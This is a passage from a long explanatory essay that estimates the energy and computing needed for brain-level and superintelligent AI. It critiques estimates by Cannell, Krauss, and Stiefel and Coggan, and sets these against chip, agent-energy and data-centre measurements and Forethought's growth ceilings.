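That is almost 200 times below the 10 femtojoules that spxtr took to be Cannell's lower bound. The cable is a sufficient counterexample to a law about metal wires, even though a real transmitter would send fewer bits than the theoretical maximum, and so lose more energy per bit, and nobody could fit such a cable between two transistors. The brain is a weaker counterexample, since Merkle's estimate for a signal in an insulated nerve fibre is 5 femtojoules per millimetre.

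Cannell later regretted calling his wire energy "fundamental". He restated it as a trade-off in which thicker wires save energy but take up space, and he conceded that carbon nanotubes might reduce the loss about a thousandfold, but with slower signals. He still finds it significant that evolution and engineers arrived at similar losses using quite different materials. Gietelink Oldenziel had once given a talk supporting Cannell's views. By the end of the contest he was much more sceptical and thought the tile model "likely invalid", though he still found many of the design trade-offs sensible.

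Wires therefore don't impose a physical limit near the brain's efficiency, but it is unclear whether or when manufacturers will build anything much better than today's short, dense wiring.

### Why brains don't just grow or shrink

Brains evolved under similar limits. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* summarizes why biologists doubt that a much larger or denser brain would be much smarter.

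Larger brains need longer connections between neurons, so signals take longer to arrive. A signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40 per cent to its speed. Thicker axons also push everything else further apart. If the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain grew enough to keep both its connections and its speed, it would force the halves so far apart that the benefit would disappear.

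Larger brains divide into specialised regions with few long connections between them. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, regards much of this specialisation as a way of coping with size rather than a sign of intelligence. A cow's brain is over 100 times as large as a mouse's, but cows are no cleverer than mice. The few long connections are still valuable. In brain-imaging studies, people with more direct links between regions did better on tests of IQ and working memory.

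Packing neurons more tightly would shorten the connections between them, and primate brains are already more tightly packed than those of most mammals. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that most neurons stay small even in primates with large brains. A human brain holds 86 billion neurons in 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent with that many would need a 45-kilogram brain.

Noise prevents neurons from shrinking much further. A neuron makes its spikes with ion channels, proteins that open and close like valves, and heat can open one by accident. A normal axon has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference. According to the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide has so few that one accidental opening can set off a false spike. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false spikes per second, and slightly thinner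 ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but opening them would take more energy.

This supports Cannell's view that the brain is a good design for its materials. Communication takes about four-fifths of the energy used in the human cortex, as one would expect if wiring were the main use of energy, and the thinnest axons are about as thin as they can be. The machine that Cannell considers possible, which is ten times narrower, would therefore have to be made of something other than living neurons.

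Few of these limits apply to machines. Metal wires have no ion channels, and their signals are so much faster that distance matters far less. Data centres also don't get their energy from food. Great apes already spend up to eight hours a day finding enough to eat, and Herculano-Houzel believes that humans could get enough energy for their larger brains only after learning to cook. The trade-off between noise and energy does apply to electronics, but at different sizes and voltages. Even for brains, Laughlin expects diminishing returns rather than a fixed maximum.

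### How much room conventional machines have

Cannell's narrower claim, about conventional machines, held up better than his model of wires, because neither DaemonicSigil's multiplier nor spxtr's cable is a design for a dense, irreversible chip. But the brain could be near the limit "for its size" without being near the limit for any conventional machine. Cannell puts the brain within a few orders of magnitude of the limit for conventional machines, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of a hundred or more.

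Ho and colleagues' ceiling for conventional silicon is a useful check because it doesn't use the tile model. The ceiling is 4.7×10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, or about 1.2×10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers. Cannell estimates that the brain does 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per joule. If each of those is equivalent to one 8-bit FLOP, chips at the ceiling would be 12 to 120 times as efficient as the brain, though the ceiling is uncertain by a factor of about five in each direction.

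At 10 watts per brain, a megawatt of such chips would support between 1.2 million and 12 million brain-equivalents. The true number could be much lower, because a synapse stores its strength where it does the multiplication, whereas most chips spend energy fetching weights from a separate memory.

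## Whether present computers use too much energy for superintelligence

Future chips may run more minds per megawatt than neurons could. Some authors instead base their estimates on the computers of their own time and conclude that a single machine mind would need more power than a large country can generate.

### Krauss's ten terawatts

Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, compared the power of a computer as capable as a human mind with the power of a brain. He put the computer at more than 10 terawatts and the brain at 10 watts, a gap of 10¹². Computers were doubling their operations per watt about every three years, so closing the gap would take

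10¹² ≈ 2⁴⁰, and 40 doublings × 3 years = 120 years

He thought 40 doublings were extremely unlikely unless computers began to work in a fundamentally different way. He saw no other obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine, so his argument is mainly about timing.

Krauss gives no source for the 10 terawatts. Sandberg calculated that it corresponds to 4×10²⁰ operations per second by assuming 25 nanojoules per operation, the average for the world's computers at the time, many of them old and inefficient. If 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match a brain, those average computers would need 25 megawatts, or 1/400,000 of Krauss's figure. Good hardware would have needed even less. The Titan X, a graphics card that Sandberg mentions, performed 6.2×10¹² FLOP/s on 250 watts, so about 160 of them would have reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 40 kilowatts.

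Reducing power use from 40 kilowatts to 10 watts requires a 4,000-fold gain in efficiency, or about 12 doublings. That would take 36 years at Krauss's rate and 19 at the rate Sandberg cites, one doubling every 1.57 years. But a machine doesn't have to match the brain's wattage to compete with people. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 40-kilowatt machine costs 4 dollars an hour in electricity.

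Sandberg also compared Krauss's figure with what computers could already do. In 2015, graphics chips could transcribe speech fairly well. If a brain's worth of computing took 10 terawatts, a 250-watt card would provide about 10⁻¹¹ of it, but understanding speech surely uses a larger share of the brain than that.

### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan turned the energy argument into a formula. They named it the Erasi equation, for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence", and they invite readers to put in their own numbers:

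E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

| Term | Meaning | Their value |
|---|---|---|
| E(brain) | Power of one human brain | 12 W |
| f | Energy a computer needs for the same computation, as a multiple of the brain's | 2.7×10¹³ |
| G | Number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must match | 8×10⁹, or 1 in the optimistic case |
| s | How far the machine must exceed them | 3 |

The value of s comes from chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours. With all 8 billion people included, the equation gives 7.8×10²⁴ watts, some 40 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. With one person, it gives 9.7×10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States, which was 1.2×10¹² watts in early 2022. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that present semiconductor technology cannot produce a superintelligence. They don't think one is impossible in principle, and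 suggest engineers might build it from organic molecules organised like living tissue.

Nearly everything depends on f. To estimate it, they used the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain down to its cells and molecules. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours, so the simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than the tissue. A mouse has ten times as many neurons as that, and a human a thousand times as many as a mouse:

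270 kW × 10 × 1,000 = 2.7 GW

2.7 GW ÷ 12 W = 2.25×10⁸

2.25×10⁸ × 30,000 = 6.75×10¹²

Stiefel and Coggan give 9×10⁸ for the middle step, which is four times the correct value, and so arrive at 2.7×10¹³. Correcting the error divides their results by four, but the single-brain machine would still need 200 times US capacity.

The choice of benchmark matters far more. By their figures, simulating a human brain would take about 4.4×10²³ FLOP for each second of thought, 440 million times the 10¹⁵ FLOP that may be enough to do the brain's work. The corrected f is therefore the product of a factor of 440 million for the detail of the simulation and a factor of about 15,000 for the inefficiency of the hardware. Newer chips have already reduced the second factor. An H100 performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses about 60 times the power of a 12-watt brain, although it works at a lower precision than a scientific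 simulation would probably require.

Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine could leave out the biological details, but insist that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out". They allow that leaving out details might save a factor of a thousand. With that saving, their own equation gives 9.7×10¹¹ watts for the single-brain machine, or 2.4×10¹¹ after the correction, which are four-fifths and one-fifth of US generating capacity. Both are enormous, but they contradict the claim that any reasonable assumptions lead to orders of magnitude more power than a large industrial nation has.

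Their energy estimate also doesn't match their definition of superintelligence. They define it by its abilities, such as solving problems that people can't, or controlling people through manipulation and better planning. But the estimate is for a machine that matches the brain's internal complexity, and they don't count "shortcuts" as intelligence. A program that used a shortcut to outplan humanity would be just as dangerous, but their estimate wouldn't cover it.

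Coggan has since restated the result more narrowly. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) present it as the energy needed to mimic the human brain, given what scientists know about its computations. They add that the Blue Brain Project has disbanded and that its approach was very different from that of language models. The estimate is plausible for detailed brain simulation.

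### Simulating neurons and doing the task

Sandberg's reply to Krauss also applies to the Erasi equation, which came seven years later. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that a person and a machine need the same energy for the same mental task, and he describes three ways the machine could need less.

Simpler models of neurons, such as Izhikevich's, can cut energy use by a factor of about 100. Hardware designed for the job can cut it by another factor of 10 to 100, because a general-purpose processor wastes energy on fixed, repetitive calculations. Together, these savings would reduce the corrected Erasi figure for one brain by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which still leaves 24 to 240 gigawatts.

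Most of the reduction would therefore have to come from different algorithms, as in Sandberg's example of sorting a list. He also gives examples from learning, where artificial networks can use mathematical operations, such as inverting a large matrix, that neurons can't perform directly because each neuron has only local information. By 2016, a network could learn to recognise objects in about a week, many months faster than a baby. Another program had learned to complete analogies in 85 minutes, using 1.6 billion snippets of text, while children take years.

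He admits these domains are small. He concludes that energy estimates are too loose to rule anything out, at least until someone understands intelligence well enough to say which computations it requires.

### Energy per finished task

AI systems now do enough work to test these predictions. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, has about a ten-thousandth of Krauss's 10 terawatts of power and a millionth of the Erasi figure for one brain. The systems that run in such data centres do a growing range of paid work, though they can't do everything a person can.

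Prices give a rough upper limit on the energy an AI agent uses for a task. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares human workers with AI agents, language models that carry out tasks step by step using software tools. The agents took 88.6 per cent less time. People charged an average of 24.79 dollars per task, while an agent cost 0.94 dollars with GPT-4o and 2.39 dollars with Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded. A person might still need to check the agents' work. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 2.39 dollars buys 24 kilowatt-hours, so a task used less than that unless the provider was selling below cost. A 10-terawatt machine would use about 280,000 dollars' worth of electricity every second, and no plausible subsidy could explain such a difference.

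Direct measurements are much lower than 24 kilowatt-hours. *AgentStop* (2026) reports the energy that small models use on consumer devices. One test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, where an attempt can take 8 to 10 minutes and 50 to 60 calls to the model. Failed attempts at these repairs used 3.0 watt-hours on average, and failed attempts at questions requiring web searches used 0.35. A brain uses 3.0 watt-hours in nine minutes and 0.35 in about one. A programmer who needed an hour for the same repair would use 20 watt-hours in the brain alone.

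Those figures are for failures, and a fair comparison has to count the energy behind each success. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) proposes exactly that measure:

energy per success = energy per attempt ÷ success rate

The model Mistral Small 24B finished every goal in the study but got only 76 per cent of them right, so each success took 1.3 times as much energy as each attempt. If half of the coding attempts failed and the successful ones used as much energy as the failed ones, each successful repair would take 6 watt-hours, which is what a brain uses in 18 minutes. Successful attempts may use somewhat more, because they accounted for more of the energy used after about the twelfth step.

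Adding more agents doesn't reliably produce better results for the energy used. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compares AI set-ups for software work across 15 combinations of task and hardware. It reports that the simplest set-up used the least energy in 11 of them and that a team of several agents never did. A team did get the best average score at finding security flaws, but it used substantially more energy.

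These measurements are for fairly small models. The largest models may use much more energy per attempt, though they would also fail less often. Even a thousandfold increase would bring a coding attempt to only 3 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 30 cents.

### Intelligence per watt

Saad-Falcon and colleagues have the most detailed data on single questions. They used 500,000 real prompts to ChatGPT, 500,000 reasoning questions and about 38,500 exam questions. They ran each query ten times, and their software recorded the chip's power every 50 milliseconds. The measurements exclude the rest of the computer and any cooling. A language model judged the chat answers against those of a much larger model, and the researchers checked the other answers against reference answers.

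The last column below is the success rate divided by the accuracy per watt, which gives the average power of the chip.

| Year | Best small model | Chip | Success rate | Accuracy per watt | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

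Over two years, the success rate tripled while power fell by about 40 per cent. The 2025 system drew about as much power as nine brains, and its success rate was 88.9 per cent on chat and 64.9 per cent on reasoning questions. Choosing the best small model for each query would raise the overall success rate to 88.7 per cent if the choice were always right.

Energy efficiency also depends on how an operator uses the hardware. A data-centre chip that answered 64 queries at once achieved 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule as one that answered them one at a time. In a simulated service, sending the easier queries to small models and the rest to a large one reduced energy use by 64 per cent, even though the sorting program was right only 80 per cent of the time. Most of that saving came from using smaller models rather than better chips. These results fit Sandberg's argument that the energy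 a task needs depends heavily on how a machine does it, but they provide little evidence about tasks that no existing model can do.

### What a megawatt of real chips delivers

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* ends with a rough estimate for 2021 hardware. He thought that if researchers knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a brain-sized model in about a month for about a million dollars. The model would run as around 1,000 agents on about 1,000 GPUs, with each agent using 1 kilowatt or less. At 1 kilowatt each, one megawatt would support 1,000 agents, compared with 50,000 at the brain's efficiency.

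He added that the world could run billions of these agents without dramatically increasing power production. That seems optimistic if each one uses a full kilowatt, since two billion would need 2 terawatts, well above the generating capacity of the United States.

Figures for Vera Rubin, the system NVIDIA was producing in 2026, make the calculation more up to date. NVIDIA specifies 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt data centre, which is 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the other equipment. The table divides the peak speed by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain.

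| Precision | FLOP/s per megawatt | Brain-equivalents | Watts for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6×10¹⁸ | 1,600 | 625 |
| 8-bit | 7×10¹⁸ | 7,000 | 143 |
| 4-bit | 1.4×10¹⁹ | 14,000 | 71 |
| 4-bit, skipping zeros | 2×10¹⁹ | 20,000 | 50 |

The 8-bit row is probably the fairest comparison, given Cannell's evidence that synapses and artificial networks need about five to eight bits. On that basis, a megawatt supports about a seventh as many brain-equivalents as it would at the brain's efficiency. That number also depends on how much computation a brain needs, and ranges from 700,000 brain-equivalents per megawatt at 10¹³ FLOP/s to 70 at 10¹⁷.

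All four rows use the manufacturer's peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach. The last row also depends on how many zeros are in the data, because the chip gains speed by skipping them. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that many engineers doubt skipping zeros will work well. It puts the chip's own power at 1,800 watts in its most efficient setting and 2,300 in its fastest. Forty thousand chips at 2,300 watts would leave only 8 of the 100 megawatts for everything else, so NVIDIA's count probably assumes a lower setting. If each chip drew 2,300 watts and its share of the other equipment drew another 700, the 8-bit count would fall from 7,000 to about 5,800.

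Another problem with the 4-bit rows is that a less precise model may need more steps to finish a job. This could offset the savings found by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who reported that each reduction in precision cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5. In an example from *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026), an agent had to summarise a company's sales by type of customer. The 4-bit model used less energy than the 8-bit one per token (the word fragment that a language model produces at each step), but more per completed task. The example covers only one type of query, with ten successful runs at each precision, so it is unclear how large the problem is in general.

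Memory is a tighter limit than speed. The 400 GPUs in a megawatt hold about 115 terabytes. At one byte per synapse, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would take up 100 terabytes, and one with 10¹⁵ wouldn't fit. The 7,000 brain-equivalents would therefore have to be copies of one mind that share a single set of stored connections, with about 2 gigabytes each for their current thoughts. Seven thousand minds with different knowledge and skills would need far more memory, or a much more compact way of storing what they know.

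The shared memory also limits how fast the copies can think. These GPUs take about 13 milliseconds to read 100 terabytes, so they can read all the connections about 77 times a second, which is close to the fastest rate at which neurons fire. A machine that had to read every connection at every step could run thousands of copies at roughly human speed but not a single copy thousands of times faster.

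### The Erasi equation with present chips

These figures give a value of f that doesn't depend on simulating neurons. The table changes only f, keeping Stiefel and Coggan's 12-watt brain and their requirement that the machine exceed people threefold. The rows for real chips assume 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain. The H100 row excludes cooling and other equipment.

| Source of f | Value of f | Three times one person | Three times all of humanity |
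|---|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation, as published | 2.7×10¹³ | 9.7×10¹⁴ W | 7.8×10²⁴ W |
| Brain simulation, corrected | 6.75×10¹² | 2.4×10¹⁴ W | 1.9×10²⁴ W |
| Corrected, with details left out | 6.75×10⁹ | 2.4×10¹¹ W | 1.9×10²¹ W |
| H100, 16-bit | 60 | 2.1 kW | 17 TW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 12 | 430 W | 3.4 TW |
| As efficient as a brain | 1 | 36 W | 290 GW |

On present chips, a machine that exceeds one person's intelligence would need little power. Even if matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the Rubin figure rises only to 43 kilowatts, which would cost about 4 dollars an hour.

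In the last column, however, a machine with three times the computing capacity of all humanity would need 3.4 terawatts, nearly three times the generating capacity of the United States. Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion therefore holds in that case, although the power needed exceeds that capacity by a factor of about three rather than trillions. The conclusion depends on their assumption that a superintelligence must do more computing than 8 billion people put together. They acknowledge that ten people working together don't achieve ten times as much as one, but they still count every brain in full in their equation. Much of what those brains do is also duplicated, because billions of people separately see, walk and hold conversations. A machine built to outdo humanity at research or planning wouldn't have to repeat that work 8 billion times.

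## How far chips, power supply and software can grow

A megawatt can power enough 2026 chips to match about 7,000 human brains, if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match one. Better chips would raise the number per megawatt, more power would raise the total, and better software would get more thinking out of each operation. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much room remains for each. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, published it as a rough note for discussion and said it was less confident in the methods and conclusions.

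Forethought estimates that effective compute could still grow by about 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) through better software and 6 through better chip technology. Building more chips could add 5 OOMs with energy captured on Earth, or 14 with all the energy the Sun emits. These are upper limits, and regulation and diminishing returns could stop progress long before it reached them.

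### Two or six orders of magnitude for chips

Forethought gives two figures for chips. About 2 OOMs remain for conventional silicon, which Ho and colleagues think could become roughly 200 times as efficient as the H100. The figure of 6 comes from Landauer's limit, which allows about 3×10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation erases at least 8 bits, and Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps:

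3×10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3×10¹⁹ FLOP/J

3×10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹³ = 3 million, or about 6.5 OOMs

Forethought's figure of 10¹³ FLOP/J for chips in early 2025 fits 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic but is too high for 16-bit. The most efficient 16-bit chips in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) were the H100, at 1.4×10¹² FLOP/J, and Meta's MTIA, at 2.1×10¹². Counting the whole site's power, Nvidia's 2026 Vera Rubin system reaches about 7×10¹² at 8 bits and 1.4×10¹³ at 4 bits. Using 16 bits throughout would change little, since the H100 is about 7 orders of magnitude below the limit if we allow 20 erasures per operation.

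The allowance of ten erasures matters much more, because present multipliers erase about 500 bits and conventional chips need about 1 electronvolt to erase each bit. The table shows how these two figures change the ceiling for 8-bit operations.

| Assumption | FLOP/J | Room above 10¹³ FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures at Landauer's limit | 3×10¹⁹ | 6.5 OOMs |
| 500 erasures at Landauer's limit | 6×10¹⁷ | 4.8 OOMs |
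| 500 erasures at 1 electronvolt | 1.2×10¹⁶ | 3.1 OOMs |
| Ho and colleagues' limit for conventional chips | 1.2×10¹⁵ | 2.1 OOMs |

A machine would have to recover almost all the energy of its signals to reach either of the top two rows, and no commercial chip does this. Six OOMs is therefore close to a physical limit for machines that erase information, and two OOMs is a practical limit for the kind of chip factories now make. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, a megawatt would run 30 billion brain-equivalents in the top row of the table and 1.2 million in the bottom row.

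### Deriving the limit for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues add up the energy that one 4-bit operation uses in transistors and in wires:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The estimate starts with the transistors and allows 3×10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules for each reliable switch. An efficient circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors. Typically only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at each step, so each multiplication takes at least 30 switches.

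Real chips have far more transistors than their arithmetic should need. An H100 has 80 billion, or about 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, but a 16-bit multiplier should need only about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times as many transistors per operation as a multiplier should need. Ho and colleagues therefore set the upper end of their range at 3,000 switches.

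They assume at least one wire per switch, between 12.5 and 190 nanometres long. The capacitance of a wire on a chip has stayed near 2 picofarads per centimetre for over a decade, because making wires thinner or moving them further apart causes other problems. They still allow for a tenfold reduction in capacitance. The voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but it would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings.

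The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, gives

transistors: 1.7×10⁻¹⁹ J × 300 ≈ 5×10⁻¹⁷ J

wires: 6.3×10⁻¹¹ F/m × 4.9×10⁻⁸ m × 300 × 0.06 V² ≈ 5.5×10⁻¹⁷ J

Together that is about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, or nearly 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and got a typical result of 4.7×10¹⁵. This is lower because the larger energy in each draw dominates the sum. They ignored current that leaks through idle transistors, since modern designs have made it very small.

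The model's treatment of memory is its most optimistic part. It counts only the wires inside the arithmetic unit. By the paper's figures, a present 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as the operation, so a chip could approach the limit only by using each fetched number many times. Chips that compute inside their memory would avoid much of this energy use, but the estimate excludes them.

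In a summary of the work, Ho and colleagues estimate that energy efficiency can still improve by 50 to 1,000 times. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) also describes conventional silicon logic as "fast approaching practical limits". Even with limited operations per joule, the total could be very large. Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at their limit, running for a year on all the primary energy the world used in 2021, would perform about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations. That is roughly ten billion times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

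### Energy for more chips

Forethought measures the room for building more chips by the energy available to run them. Data centres used 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10 to 20 per cent of that, so AI's share was 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. Forethought thinks the share could rise about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could then increase the energy supply about 3,000 times:

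100 × 3,000 = 300,000, or about 5.5 OOMs

If AI used 10 to 20 per cent of the 47 gigawatts that data centres drew in 2024, multiplying its share by 300,000 gives 1,400 to 2,800 terawatts. That is 70 to 140 times humanity's present energy use, though only about 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The ground receives roughly 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. To power AI alone, panels that converted a fifth of it into electricity would have to cover 35 to 70 million square kilometres, a quarter to a half of all the land on Earth. Powering the rest of an economy that had grown 3,000-fold would take more than the remaining land, so some panels would have to be placed on the oceans.

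Nuclear power would need less land, but generating 1,400 to 2,800 terawatts would release at least 3 to 5 watts of extra heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is comparable to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Generating a tenth as much power would be much less disruptive and would lower the ceiling by only one order of magnitude.

The further 9 OOMs come from collecting sunlight in space. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a civilisation that captured most of it would gain roughly a billionfold increase. The estimate covers only energy, not the materials and factories such a project would require.

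### Twelve orders of magnitude for software

The software estimate is the largest single item and has the weakest evidence behind it. Forethought starts by comparing a person's learning with the training of a future language model that it calls GPT-6. It assumes that GPT-6 will take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, by extending the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. For the person, it uses the brain's computation over about 30 years:

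10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

If an operation in the model is as useful as one in a brain, the model learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a human, so software could improve by that factor before it matched human learning.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden multiply seven factors to estimate how far software could go beyond the brain.

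| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain-sized network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 times |

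The low ends of the ranges multiply to about 7,000, or almost 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and the high ends to 9×10¹³, or 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 OOMs was extreme and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered the upper end to 10. Adding the 5 OOMs below the brain gives a range of 9 to 15 OOMs, with a midpoint of 12.

The 5-OOM gap depends on two uncertain numbers. If matching the brain takes 10¹³ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵, the gap becomes 7 or 3 OOMs. Forethought's figure for GPT-6's training computation is also a guess. It is 200 times that of xAI's Grok 4, which at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP is the largest run listed in *Power & grid demand*, a compilation of Epoch AI's data. If a model trained with as much computation as Grok 4 matched a person per operation, its training would be only 2.7 OOMs less efficient than human learning, and the midpoint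 would fall from 12 to about 10 OOMs.

Most of the range above the brain comes from the first factor, the amount of data. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, derived from language models, a network should be trained on about 20 pieces of data per adjustable connection. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would therefore need 2×10¹⁵ pieces, but Davidson and Houlden count only one per second of life, or about 10⁹. By that rule, a smaller network trained on more data should be able to reach the same ability with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less computation.

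Nobody has shown that the rule applies to brains, as Davidson and Houlden accept. One piece of data per second also seems low for an animal that can recognise ten images a second. Without this factor, the others multiply to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude.

Past progress covers only a small part of the distance. The largest measured gain Davidson and Houlden found was a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model equal to GPT-2. For the rest they relied on opinion. In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of them said he had asked various people to guess the size of each gain, then had others review the answers. He agreed that the true uncertainty was "way bigger" than the range in their simulation.

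The 12 OOMs describe how much better a system could become with a fixed amount of training computation. They don't mean that a megawatt could run a trillion times as many human-level minds. Davidson and Houlden think the possible reduction in the computation needed for a fixed ability could be much smaller than 12 OOMs, because no program could learn to do everything a person does from a trivial amount of calculation.

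The compute needed to run a trained model may fall more slowly than the compute needed to train it. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling training efficiency cuts running compute by a factor of √2, so a gain of 12 orders of magnitude in training efficiency would cut running compute by 6. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes instead that doubling effective training compute halves running compute. Over 12 orders of magnitude, the two assumptions lead to estimates of brain-equivalents per megawatt that differ by a factor of a million.

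### Adding the ceilings together

Since the gains multiply, their orders of magnitude (OOMs) add. The middle column below gives Forethought's totals. The last column replaces Forethought's 6 OOMs for chips with the 2 that conventional silicon allows.

| Sources of growth | Chips near Landauer's limit | Conventional chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 12 OOMs | 12 OOMs |
| Software and better chips | 18 OOMs | 14 OOMs |
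| Also more chips, on Earth's energy | 23 OOMs | 19 OOMs |
| Also more chips, on the Sun's energy | 32 OOMs | 28 OOMs |

Someone with a fixed one-megawatt supply can use only the first two rows. The 9-to-15 range for software adds more uncertainty than the choice of chip technology. Reversible computing could raise the limit on chips further, though nobody knows how far in practice.

### How fast the ceilings could come closer

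None of these totals includes a date, so the table shows how long each would take to reach at roughly its recent rate of growth. The chip rate comes from Epoch AI, the software rate comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and the energy rate is the growth in all data centres' electricity use from 2024 to 2025.

| Ceiling | Improvement needed | Recent rate | Years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
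| Conventional chips | 200 times | 1.4 times a year | 16 |
| Landauer's limit | 3 million times | 1.4 times a year | 44 |
| Software | 10¹² times | 3 times a year | 25 |
| Energy on Earth | 300,000 times | 1.17 times a year | 80 |

These rates will change. AI systems could speed up the research, but further gains could also become harder to find. Gains in chip efficiency already show signs of slowing at a fixed precision. A Rubin GPU performs about 4×10¹⁵ 16-bit FLOP/s on 1,800 to 2,300 watts, which is only 1.2 to 1.6 times the operations per joule of the H100 from four years earlier. Growth of 40 per cent a year would have raised efficiency nearly fourfold. Much of the newer chip's advantage is in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, and designers can't shorten numbers much below 4 bits.

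Each kind of progress also involves a delay. According to Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, developers need months to train a new model, although they can improve an existing one faster. Better chip technology takes months to bring into a factory, and printing the new chips takes many months more. Building a new factory takes years. Software therefore has the shortest delay, although its upper limit is the least certain.

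### The largest sites

Single AI sites have grown much faster than data centres as a whole. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. China may have a site of similar size. James (2026) reported in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that the developer Z.ai had finished building one with only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it.

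However, a data center's power is a poor guide to its computing capacity. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* puts Colossus 2 at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and New Carlisle at 818,000, so Colossus 2 has about 1.5 times as much computing capacity per megawatt.

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a 300,000-fold increase would take under 11 years. But announced projects imply slower growth. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, which is 4.6 times the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026, while the seven-month trend would give about 11 times. Developers could still start a larger project, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the biggest sites go from empty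 land to operation in under two years.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* counts 20.2 million H100-equivalents of AI chips sold worldwide through 2025. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, these chips have the computing power of about 20 million human brains, or one for every 400 people.

### Electricity, money and memory

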